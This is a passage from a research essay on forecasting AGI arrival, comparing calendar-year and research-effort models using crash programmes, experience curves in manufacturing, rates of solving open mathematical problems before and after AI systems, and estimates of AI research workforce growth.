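### Cancer and fusion

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976. The National Cancer Institute's annual budget rose from about $230 million in 1971 to more than $800 million in 1977, a little more than doubling after inflation. No cure arrived, and the age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, largely because fewer people smoke.

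This failure is compatible with a fairly high λ. If λ is 0.5, slightly more than doubling the budget makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, so a goal fifty years away would still take about 33 years. In 1971 biologists had not identified any human cancer genes. Imatinib, a drug that made one deadly leukaemia manageable, shows how long it could take to get from a discovery to a treatment. Researchers found the abnormal chromosome behind this leukaemia in 1960, but did not work out which protein it produces until the 1980s. The drug, which blocks that protein, reached patients in 2001. More money would have shortened some of those intervals, but nobody could design the drug before the protein was known.

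American physicists began trying to generate power from controlled fusion in 1951. In 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan that linked budgets to dates. With the largest budget the planners thought they could use well, they expected a demonstration power plant to operate in 1990. Three smaller budgets moved that date to 1993, 1998 and 2005. If funding stayed at roughly its existing level, they expected no demonstration plant.

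All four dates passed without a demonstration plant. The plan was never tested, because American funding fell in the 1980s and never followed any of the four paths for long. Supporters of fusion often cite this to argue that the delay was the government's choice, but the dates could have been wrong even with full funding. The people who produced them wanted the money, and Apollo's planners missed their date by almost two years despite getting theirs. The fusion planners also expected limited gains from higher spending. They estimated 14 years with the largest budget and 29 with the smallest of the four, so the largest would only have halved the wait.

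Fusion also has a serial constraint. Physicists learn how hot gas behaves in a large machine by building one, and each machine takes years to design, build and run before they can settle the design of the next. The main international experiment, ITER, has been under construction in France since 2010.

### Ready science and forgotten failures

Apollo and the atomic bomb are a biased sample of crash programmes, because people remember them for having worked. Wartime research as a whole gives a better sample. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 research contracts between 1940 and 1945, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) collects the records of OSRD's entire medical programme, about 570 contracts with outside researchers, and describes its wartime results as mixed.

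The malaria programme, for example, tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people to find a replacement for quinine, the standard treatment, after Japan cut off the supply. Soldiers ended up taking atabrine, a German drug that had been on sale before the war, once researchers had worked out how to use it safely. Malaria research may have moved faster in one year than in the previous ten, as one historian wrote, but it produced no new drug in time for the war. Chloroquine, which came out of the search, became a major treatment only afterwards.

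The programmes also began when the science looked ready, which makes spending appear more effective than it was. OSRD mostly had to rely on existing basic science, and all four of the projects that Gross and Sampat studied in detail (radar, fission, penicillin and malaria) built on earlier discoveries. Fission research received only a few hundred thousand dollars until late 1941, and some of OSRD's leaders doubted that it deserved even that. The large sums came after British and American experiments had made a bomb look feasible. Comparing the pace before and after 1941 would attribute to the money progress that was partly due to those experiments, and so would overestimate λ. Gross and Sampat say that without a counterfactual nobody can be certain which features of the wartime effort mattered.

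There is better evidence on what happened after the war. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) compares patenting across combinations of counties and technologies. By 1970, the combinations that had received the most wartime research were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than those that had received none, though the two groups had followed similar trends before the war. Later government funding explains only part of this growth. New firms and inventors had also moved in.

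This measures how a temporary boost attracted more effort over the following decades, and some of those inventors would otherwise have worked elsewhere, so it isn't an estimate of λ. But American patenting also pulled ahead of foreign patenting in the same technologies, which suggests that the gain didn't come only from people moving within the country. A forecaster who expects an AI hiring boom to end should therefore not assume the field will return to its old size.

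### The programmes measured in doublings

The units for counting trials differ most in crash programmes. Suppose a forecaster in 1941 had given the atomic bomb the same starting odds that Davidson gives AGI, which are 1 in 300 per calendar year or about 6% per doubling of effort, with one virtual success. Counting in calendar years, the forecaster would have put the chance of success by July 1945 at 1.2%.

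Counting doublings gives a much higher figure. About a tenth of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion went on research. Roughly $300,000 had been spent on fission before the project, so this research amounted to more than nine doublings, which give a 37% chance of success. If earlier nuclear physics also counts and was worth $20 million, the same research adds only 3.5 doublings and the chance is 18%. A λ below 1 would lower both figures, because so much of the work was done in parallel.

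The War on Cancer looks much smaller when measured in doublings. The National Cancer Institute had existed since 1937, so its larger budgets probably added between one and two doublings to its cumulative spending by 1977. At the same odds per doubling, the campaign had a 6% to 11% chance of success. Counting calendar years instead gives it a slightly better chance than the bomb, because its campaigners allowed more time.

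Log effort therefore fits the two outcomes better, but two cases chosen with hindsight are weak evidence. The physicists working on the bomb in 1941 also knew roughly what they needed to build, whereas cancer researchers in 1971 did not know what caused most of the diseases they hoped to cure. That difference alone could explain why one programme succeeded and the other failed, whichever unit is right.

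## Forecasting technology by elapsed time or by cumulative production

Manufacturing offers many more cases than crash programmes do. Researchers have decades of cost and output records for dozens of products, so they can test whether elapsed time or cumulative production better predicts progress. This choice resembles the one between calendar years and log effort, although the records cover production instead of research.

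### Two laws that usually agree

Moore's law applies to more than chips. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage every year:

cost = B · e^(−mt)

Wright's law is named after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of making aircraft in 1936. Cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = C · x^(−w)

where

- t is time in years, and x is the number of units made so far;
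- m and w set how fast cost falls;
- B and C are constants.

If w is 0.32, each doubling lowers cost by 20%, which is about what Wright found for aircraft.

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws coincide if cumulative production grows exponentially. Suppose x = A · e^(gt), where A is a constant and g is the growth rate. Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = C · A^(−w) · e^(−wgt)

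This is Moore's law with m = wg, so w = m/g. The same thing happens with research effort when a workforce grows steadily.

With solar panels, for example, a forecaster would have predicted the same price by counting years or by counting panels produced. In the data from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), the price fell at a continuous rate of 12.1% a year while cumulative production rose at 31.8%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a w of 0.38. Cumulative production doubled every 2.2 years, and the price fell by 23% with each doubling.

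The table compares Sahal's formula with direct estimates of w for five of their technologies.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in cumulative production | w from Sahal's formula | w estimated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 89% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Solar panels | 11% | 37% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Beer | 4% | 16% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
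| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The formula does worst for wind turbines, whose cumulative production grew the least steadily of the five.

But counting each panel as an equal step fails, as counting researcher-years did for chips. Cumulative production rose more than 300,000-fold over the forty years of data. If each panel had lowered the price by the same percentage, the price would have been falling hundreds of thousands of times as fast at the end as at the start.

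### Tests on later data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran the first rigorous test of the two laws against each other. They collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years. For each year, they fitted each law to the earlier data, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They tested several other formulas the same way and analysed 37,745 forecast errors in all.

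Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Moore's law did slightly worse at long range, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. They measured error as the number of powers of ten between the forecast and the actual cost, and modelled its square root. For every formula they compared, the square root started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by 0.024 to 0.028 for each further year ahead. In the middle of those ranges, a ten-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of roughly 1.5, and a twenty-year forecast by about 3. Forecast error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

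Annual production alone gave worse short-range forecasts than cumulative production. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past costs well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. When time and production rise together, almost any weighting of the two can fit past costs.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with 51 technologies and a different statistical model. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, even when they used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. One reason is that a cumulative total smooths out booms and slumps. If production grows by an average of 10% a year, yearly growth in the cumulative total has only about a twentieth of the variance of yearly growth in production. Log cumulative production then rises in nearly a straight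 line, so it closely tracks elapsed time. However, an earlier study by Stephan Alberth, in 2008, found Wright's law far superior.

Even with a known trend, these forecasts become much less reliable over time. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk, in which each year's cost changes by a constant percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They tested this on 53 technologies. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast is

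K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where

- K is the typical size of a yearly shock;
- τ (tau) is the number of years ahead;
- m is now the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend.

A ten-year forecast based on five past changes typically has five times the error of a one-year forecast. Two-thirds of the squared error at ten years comes from misjudging the trend, and the rest from new shocks. For solar panels, where K is about 0.15, the ten-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of 2.3. Farmer and Lafond found that actual errors were larger than this simple version of the model predicts, and they matched the errors better by letting shocks carry over from one year to the next.

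The rate of improvement also has to come from each technology's own record. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, two years before solar panels were first put to practical use, on a satellite. Nuclear electricity has since become two or three times as expensive, while the price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Elapsed time predicts a technology's costs well only if we already know how fast they have been falling, and AGI has no record of costs.

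### Falling costs also raise production

People buy more of something when it gets cheaper, so production would rise as cost fell even if manufacturers learned nothing from making more. The relationship described by Wright's law therefore doesn't by itself show that making more of something makes it cheaper, although it seems to imply that.

The economist William Nordhaus showed in 2014 that fitting Wright's law can credit production with cost declines it did not cause. Suppose advances in other industries lower a product's cost by 5% a year, however much of it anyone makes. Suppose also that sales would grow by 5% a year at a constant price, and that each 1% fall in price adds another 1%. Production then grows by about 10% a year, and eventually so does cumulative production. Someone fitting Wright's law would get an exponent w of 5/10, or 0.5, and conclude that each doubling of cumulative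 production cuts costs by 29%, even though production has no effect on cost in this example.

*Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) notes that Nordhaus considered values of w between 0 and 0.5 realistic and thought that ignoring outside progress biases estimates upwards. Research data can have the same bias, because progress in AI has probably attracted researchers. A forecaster who overlooks this could expect too much progress from a hiring boom.

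Costs can also fall without any commercial production. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies that improved significantly before anyone sold them. Deliberate research produced these gains through new materials, changes to manufacturing processes and smaller features. Lafond and colleagues also cite a 2016 study in which costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially.

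Funk and Magee's cases are strong evidence that production is not the only cause of progress. They don't favour calendar time over effort, because researchers were working throughout, even though a forecaster who counted only units sold would have recorded no activity.

### Military production in the Second World War

To tell the two laws apart, researchers need data in which production changes for reasons unrelated to cost and does not grow exponentially. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found both conditions in American military production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. Commanders ordered what they needed to win battles, with little regard for price, and later cut many of their orders.

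Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September, but output had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling anyway, roughly in line with Wright's law.

The study used three data sets. The first contained monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series covering aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second gave an early and a late cost for each of 523 military products, and the third tracked prices in War Department contracts. Lafond and colleagues modelled the percentage change in cost as a constant, representing time, plus a term proportional to the percentage growth in cumulative production, representing experience.

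| Measure of cost | Average fall per month | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the fall due to experience | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 46% | 54% |

The two contributions were therefore roughly equal overall, and the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. Adding the current rate of production to the model made little difference.

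The evidence is weakest for contract prices, where neither time nor experience had a statistically significant effect when the model included both. Individual products also varied widely. Time and cumulative production were still correlated, at 0.59 to 0.86, though less than in most peacetime data.

The results depend partly on how much experience manufacturers are assumed to have had before the war. American factories built an estimated 60,000 aircraft before the war and about 300,000 during it, so Lafond and colleagues credited each aircraft model in the second dataset with earlier experience equal to 20% of its wartime output. Time's share was often larger under other assumptions, but it exceeded about 70% only under implausible ones.

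"Time" in this model covers everything that didn't depend on how many units factories had already made. Labour hours fell with time by 2.2% a month, or 23% a year. Of the 51 technologies in the earlier comparison, only transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes got cheaper that fast. It is hard to believe that aircraft factories would have improved that quickly in any four years of the century. The trend probably includes the effects of new machinery and the rapid growth of military research, for which the study had no monthly figures by product.

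The wartime results show that a field can benefit from work that its own cumulative total leaves out, but they don't show that half of progress comes from waiting. For AGI, that work could include better chips or mathematics developed for other purposes. Such outside progress is a reason to give calendar time some weight even if λ is 1 among AI researchers, but only while the outside work continues.

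### When production growth slows

The laws should also give different forecasts in peacetime, because production can't grow exponentially forever. Many technologies spread slowly, then quickly, then level off. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) assembled a database of 120 mature technologies to study this pattern in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*.

Solar power may provide a test of the two laws. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth must slow before then. Moore's law puts the average cost of solar electricity in 2050 at about $8 per megawatt-hour, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible scenarios for slower growth. Even this gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either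 forecast, and Baumgärtner and Farmer call the choice between the laws an open question.

Their wind power data include a case that fits neither law. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980. But the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not trended down in almost three decades, even though installed capacity grew roughly exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines are harder to install, and that this cancels out what builders learn. If one part of a problem stops improving with either time or experience, it eventually limits progress on the whole. In their forecast, wind power never costs much less than $35 per megawatt-hour.

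### From cheaper products to AGI

Wright's law resembles counting doublings of effort, and Moore's law resembles counting calendar years. Their similar forecasting performance is mild evidence that both units work about equally well while growth is steady, though the wartime study suggests that neither is complete when growth changes abruptly. But making a product isn't the same as inventing one. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied better ways of manufacturing a fixed design, not improvements from new designs.

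*Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) adds that the cost of a technology doesn't generally follow Wright's law until the technology is on the market, and may rise before then. If research spending and production grow together, a model that includes only production will also count gains from research as gains from production. A w estimated from factory output therefore can't be converted into a return on researcher-years.

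The technologies in these tests are also a favourable selection. Lafond and colleagues began with 53 that had improved significantly, mostly from published studies of experience curves. A product that nobody managed to build has no cost record to include, so the tests provide little evidence about how often sustained effort fails.

The largest difference is that AGI is a threshold. Analysts can compare a forecast of solar prices with the actual price every year, but they have no agreed measure of how far current systems are from AGI. INET Oxford, the institute behind most of these tests, plans to study how quickly AI's capabilities improve. That may produce better trends to extrapolate, but a forecaster would still need to know what level counts as AGI. If a measure of performance improves by 10% a year, a tenfold improvement takes about 24 years and a hundredfold improvement about 48. A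 forecaster who knew the rate exactly, but not which of those improvements AGI requires, would be left with two possible dates about 24 years apart.

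## Solution rates of open mathematical problems before and after AI

Unlike solar prices, mathematical problems have a threshold, because each one stays open until someone solves it. Lists of famous problems also include unsolved ones, whereas cost records leave out products nobody managed to build. In 2026 AI systems began solving famous problems in large numbers, so mathematics shows what can happen to a steady yearly rate when research inputs change abruptly.

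### A half-life of 117 years

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved. In 2014 AI Impacts listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the date each was posed and the date it was resolved, if any. The group updated the list for its *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020).

Many of these conjectures are still open, and leaving them out would make conjectures look easier than they are. AI Impacts therefore used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each age, it calculates the share of conjectures still open at that age that mathematicians resolved before the next. A conjecture posed 30 years ago and still open counts up to age 30 and then drops out of the calculation. If mathematicians resolve 10% of conjectures in the first 20 years and 10% of the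 rest in the next 20, then 81% are still open after 40.

The results closely fit a curve with a half-life of 117 years, with half of the conjectures still open at that age and a quarter at 234 years. An open conjecture therefore has the same chance of being resolved each year however old it is, about 0.59%, or 1 in 170. Davidson used this figure as one guide to the first-trial probability of AGI.

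The sample has opposing biases. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimated rate too high. But especially hard conjectures may also be more famous, which would make it too low. The far end of the curve is based on few cases.

A list drawn up in advance avoids the first of these problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven open problems and offered a million dollars for each solution. At a rate of 0.59% a year, mathematicians would have solved one of the seven, on average, by the start of 2026. They had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture (Pagel 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). One success would also fit a rate several times higher or lower, so this is only a rough check.

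### A flat rate in a growing profession

There are far more mathematicians now than two centuries ago, so a constant yearly resolution rate is surprising if each researcher-year has the same chance of success. If the profession grows by 3% a year, there are 32 times as many mathematicians 117 years after a conjecture is posed, and its yearly chance of resolution should be 32 times as high.

That calculation assumes that the share of mathematicians working on each conjecture stays constant. But more mathematicians also pose more conjectures, so the number working on each one may not have grown much.

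Differences in difficulty can also hide a rise in each conjecture's chance of being solved. Suppose half of all conjectures have a 2% chance of being solved each year and the other half have a 0.2% chance. The average chance starts at 1.1%. After a century, most of the easier ones are solved and the average for those left is about 0.45%. If the measured rate stays flat instead, the chance for each remaining conjecture must have risen about 2.4-fold.

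Log effort predicts a flat solution rate if all earlier mathematics counts towards the cumulative total, because a steadily growing total doubles at regular intervals. If only work done since the conjecture was posed counts, the total doubles quickly at first. At 3% growth, the yearly chance of a solution would be nearly four times as high when the conjecture is 10 years old as when it is 100, which the AI Impacts curve doesn't show. The flat rate is therefore compatible with both calendar years and the broader version of log effort. It counts against raw effort, though less strongly than it first appears.

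### Thirty-two problems in six months

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then counted how many of the highest-ranked ones people or AI systems had resolved. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

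The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that determine how evenly prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November, working with the company's internal Claude models. Pagel reports that Alpöge and another mathematician also posted a claimed solution to a second Clay problem that month. If that solution is correct, two of the six remaining Clay problems were solved in a single year. At the old rate, the chance of that was about 1 in 1,900.

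For the top 100, the old rate was at most 31 problems in 34 years, or 0.91 a year. If the list always contained about a hundred open problems, each had at most a 0.91% chance of being solved in a given year, which is close to the Wikipedia figure. The record of four in one year is also unremarkable, because a constant rate of 0.91 a year gives a 38% chance that at least one year in 34 will have four or more.

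At that rate, the expected number of solutions in six months is 0.46. If problems are solved independently, the probability of 32 or more solutions is about 3 in 10^47. Even if every year had matched the record, the probability would be about 2 in 10^27.

Solutions aren't independent, because one new method can solve several problems. If all 32 solutions came from four breakthroughs, and breakthroughs used to arrive as often as single solutions did, the chance of four or more in six months would still have been only 1 in 800. Clustering makes the result much less extreme, but it is still unlikely under a constant rate.

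The result doesn't depend on ranking problems by mentions either. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that a single OpenAI release in October contained results on 90 of those 500.

### How much extra research would explain it

If the amount of research determines how many problems are solved, we can work out how much research must have been done in those six months. We assume the mathematical workforce had been growing by 4.3% a year, the rate Davidson took as typical of research, and use the highest possible earlier solution rate, 31 problems in 34 years.

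| Unit | What the six months must contain | Pace of research, compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 35 years | Impossible |
| Researcher-years | 19 years of work at 2025 staffing | 37 times |
| Doublings of cumulative effort | 2.1 doublings, or 80 years of work at 2025 staffing | 160 times |

Counting researcher-years requires less than 35 years of work because the average workforce between 1992 and 2025 was about half its final size. Counting doublings requires more because the cumulative total was already large. With growth of 4.3% a year, that total equalled about 24 years of work at 2025 staffing, and 2.1 doublings multiply it by 4.4. Slower past growth would bring the two figures closer. At 2% a year, they would be about 50 and 100 times.

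These figures assume that λ is 1, meaning that researchers lose nothing by working in parallel. If λ is 0.5 and each doubling of effective effort has the same chance of success, the workforce would have had to be about 11,000 times its 2025 size.

### A different kind of researcher

Far fewer people than that joined mathematics. Some amateurs became more active, such as Wouter van Doorn, a customer-service worker who had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics. He took six months off to work on problems, partly because language models were improving (Quanta Magazine, 2026). But Fortune (2026) reports that US federal funding for mathematics research had fallen by roughly 72% and that PhD admissions at top research universities were down 15% that autumn.

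AI systems did a lot of work, but probably not enough to explain the jump by quantity alone. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released papers on 372 of them. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. They very roughly estimate the average computing cost per result at $100 to $1,000, or 1 million to 20 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding an earlier set of ten results took about $2,000 worth of tokens, or $200 each, which is in the same range.

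Someone thinking at 100 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would produce about 16 million tokens. At that rate, if failed attempts used as many tokens as successful ones, the 4,000 attempts equal 250 to 5,000 researcher-years. A profession of only 10,000 people does 5,000 researcher-years of work in six months, so this run would at most have doubled the amount of research done in that time. Other companies were also working on open problems, and the most striking result in OpenAI's release used much more computing than average. Even so, a 37-fold increase in research seems implausible, and a 160-fold increase even more so.

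The results of people working without AI suggest the same thing. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes djbinder's figures for the top 300 problems. Of the 95 resolved in 2026, people without AI resolved seven, and AI systems, or people working with them, resolved the other 88. Seven a year is about 2.5% of the list, a few times the old rate for the top 100. Seven is a small number, and lower-ranked problems may be easier, but unaided mathematicians clearly didn't become 70 times as productive.

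The systems seem to have done better at connecting distant parts of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Human mathematicians specialise because there is so much to learn, so few would know both the technique and the two problems. An AI system that knows most of the literature could try combinations that nobody knew enough to try.

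djbinder found little evidence that AI's success came from low-effort mass search, such as hunting for counterexamples to false conjectures. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. They made up 21% of the results in OpenAI's release.

We could still defend the effort-based units by counting a year of AI work as many human researcher-years. That may well be correct, but if we choose the number to match the solved problems, they can't also be evidence for the unit. For the same reason, we can learn little from the episode about λ, which describes the effect of adding more researchers of the same kind.

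### Proofs compared with other research

Mathematics is unusually favourable to a fast researcher because a proof needs no cell cultures, factories or long training runs, and software can check it. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. An AI system can therefore quickly tell whether an idea has worked, which is much harder in research with slow experiments or no clear test of success.

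Serial steps remained, but they became much shorter. OpenAI's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two new results from the same release. In an ordinary year, one team might have waited for another to publish before building on its work, but these three papers are dated within two days of one another. A field that had to build a machine between those steps couldn't have moved so fast.

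The counts also treat very different problems as equal. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of open problems that mathematicians sort into tiers by significance, because a single total would hide the difference between a curiosity and a major theorem. Credit is also hard to assign. Epoch AI declined to count one problem as solved by AI after its authors said that nobody could clearly separate the human and AI contributions.

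Famous problems are also unrepresentative of open problems. AI companies had good reason to work on them, whereas a young mathematician who spent ten years on the Riemann hypothesis would probably have had nothing to publish. The chance of solving a problem may therefore have risen more for the top 100 than for mathematics as a whole.

The rate of 32 problems solved in six months may not last. The first problems solved were presumably the ones best suited to current systems. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), says people are now mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". If AI poses few worthwhile problems to replace them, the number solved each year could fall sharply even as the systems improve.

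### What happens to a yearly rate

The calendar-year rate described mathematics well for a long time, then became wrong by a factor of about 70 within six months. It had worked because the conditions that determine how fast mathematicians solve problems were changing gradually. A long record of steady progress is good evidence of the rate under those conditions, but little evidence of how long they will last.

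A forecaster who assumes a single constant rate also learns too slowly after such a change. Combining the record since 1992 with the six months of 2026 gives 63 problems solved in 34.5 years, or 1.8 a year, even though the rate in those six months was 64 a year. The 34 earlier years dominate the average.

Evidence from outside the record would have been more useful. djbinder recalls that AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold medals in mid-2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. This was a reason to doubt that the next decade's solution rate would resemble the last one's, though it didn't show when the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved.

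The calendar-year forecast for AGI depends on a similar assumption, which is less secure now that AI does part of AI research. A small chance of an abrupt change can matter as much as the measured rate. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 had given a 1% chance that the solution rate for the next year would be 64 a year, and a 99% chance that it would stay at 0.9. The expected number of problems solved that year would have been 1.5, about two-fifths of it from the 1% case.

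## Counting AI research effort since 1956

A forecaster who counts effort instead of years needs to know how much AI research people have done and how fast the total is growing. Nobody has kept a continuous record of the number of AI researchers, so any estimate of growth since 1956 has to combine a few modern counts with a guess about the starting number.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

The narrowest definition covers only people trying to build general intelligence. It includes some of the founders at Dartmouth and many researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind today, but probably only a small minority of the field in the decades between. It also leaves out relevant work by people with other goals, such as the Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 and were mainly trying to improve machine translation.

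A middle definition covers anyone whose main job is developing new AI methods or systems. The widest definition also counts the engineers who design the chips and write the general software AI depends on, most of whom were working for other customers. The middle definition seems best for forecasting AGI, because it includes useful work by people with aims narrower than AGI without treating all of computing as an attempt at AGI.

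The boundary of AI research is still unclear. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), classes 41% of computer science papers from 2024 as AI. About 13% of those concern generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

Business decisions also affect which engineers are included in an AI company's headcount. When Epoch AI studied companies' career pages for *AI lab job postings*, OpenAI was advertising 21 jobs related to custom chips, while Anthropic, which was not developing its own chips, was advertising none. Engineers who do similar work can therefore be counted as employees of one AI company but as employees of another's supplier.

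### The sources Davidson used in 2021

Davidson could not find a direct count of AI researchers over time, and the available sources suggested growth of anywhere from 3% to 21% a year. Attendance at the largest conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018. OECD data showed AI publications growing by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3% a year over the last ten of those years. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the number of researchers grew by between 3% and 12% a year.

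Davidson also cited two headcounts. One put the number of published AI researchers at 22,400 in 2019, which implies growth of 13% a year if there were ten in 1956. The other, by the Chinese technology company Tencent, put the number at 200,000 in 2017, which implies 17%.

Davidson preferred a growth rate of 11.4% a year, which the AI Index for 2019 gives as the average for peer-reviewed AI papers over twenty years. But *Introducing the AI Index 2019 Report* (2019) gives the total rise between 1998 and 2018 as "more than 300%". A fourfold rise over twenty years is about 7% a year, whereas growth of 11.4% a year would have multiplied the number of papers almost ninefold.

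Part of the gap may come from averaging yearly growth rates. If papers rise by 50% one year and fall by a third the next, the average growth is 8% a year, but the number of papers is back where it started. Cumulative effort depends on the compound rate. In Davidson's calculations, using a growth rate of 7% instead of 11% lowers the central log-effort forecast for 2036 from 7.9% to 6.0%.

The figure of 22,400 also needs a small correction because it describes 2018. Element AI (2019), a Canadian company, counted people who had published at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018. The number was 19% higher than in 2017 and 36% higher than in 2015, so it grew by an average of 11% a year over the three years, but only about 7% a year from 2015 to 2017.

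TechHQ's *There's a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity* notes that the count may miss independent researchers and people at private laboratories and think tanks. VentureBeat's *Global AI talent pool is growing but there's still a shortage* (2019) gives another measure from the same Element AI report, the number of people describing themselves as AI professionals on LinkedIn, which rose from 22,000 to more than 36,000 in a year. Some of that rise probably came from people changing their job titles.

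### Newer counts of papers and people

The 2026 AI Index counts about 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an average rise of 9% a year, though growth in 2024 was slower, at 6.3%. Digital Science, which runs a large research database, uses a much narrower definition. Its 2025 study, announced by Ellis (2025) in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, covers 2000 to 2024. According to EducationWorld, AI publications grew over that period from just under 10,000 a year to 60,000, or about 8% a year.

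The two sources differ more than fourfold on the number of papers in 2024 but nearly agree on growth. Agreement on growth is more useful for counting doublings, because a definition that includes four times as many papers every year multiplies past and future effort equally.

A definition that widens over time is a bigger problem. The United Nations University reports that AI-related papers in the natural sciences grew by 26% in 2025. Many of their authors are presumably chemists or biologists using AI, and counting them as AI researchers would make AI research appear to grow much faster than it has.

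Headcounts are even harder to compare. Using data from the company Zeki, Stanford HAI counts 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. The 21 countries in its chart, which do not include China, have about 523,000 in total. Treating this total as a continuation of Element AI's 22,400 would imply that the field has grown by 57% a year since 2018, with nearly all of the increase coming from the change of definition.

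Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reports that China has 30,000 AI researchers, using Digital Science's data. Zeki's figure for the United States is seven times as large, yet the article describes China's talent pool as "dwarfing" those of its nearest rivals.

A stricter definition would count only people with doctorates. In Zeki's data, 42% of the Americans have one, compared with 19% of the Indians. Applying each country's share to its headcount gives about 194,000 people with doctorates across the 21 countries. This count would still include people who have moved into management or product work, and it would leave out many capable engineers without doctorates.

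Conference attendance has grown too. The 16 conferences that Stanford HAI tracks drew about 101,000 people in 2025. The largest, NeurIPS, had 26,380, compared with an expected 13,500 in 2019 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index 2019 Report*). That is 12% growth a year, but some of it may come from online attendance, which organisers find hard to measure. Attendance also includes recruiters, investors and students who may never do research.

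| Measure | Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers, AI Index 2019 | 1998–2018 | About 7% |
| AI papers, Digital Science | 2000–2024 | 8% |
| AI papers, AI Index 2026 | 2013–2024 | 9% |
| Authors at 21 leading conferences | 2015–2018 | 11% |
| NeurIPS attendance | 2019–2025 | 12% |
| AI patents granted | 2010–2024 | 29% |

Patent counts are the outlier, and they depend heavily on national policy. China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024, up from less than 20% of a far smaller total in 2015. The other measures suggest that the number of researchers has grown by about 7% to 12% a year in recent decades.

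### Why papers are becoming a worse guide

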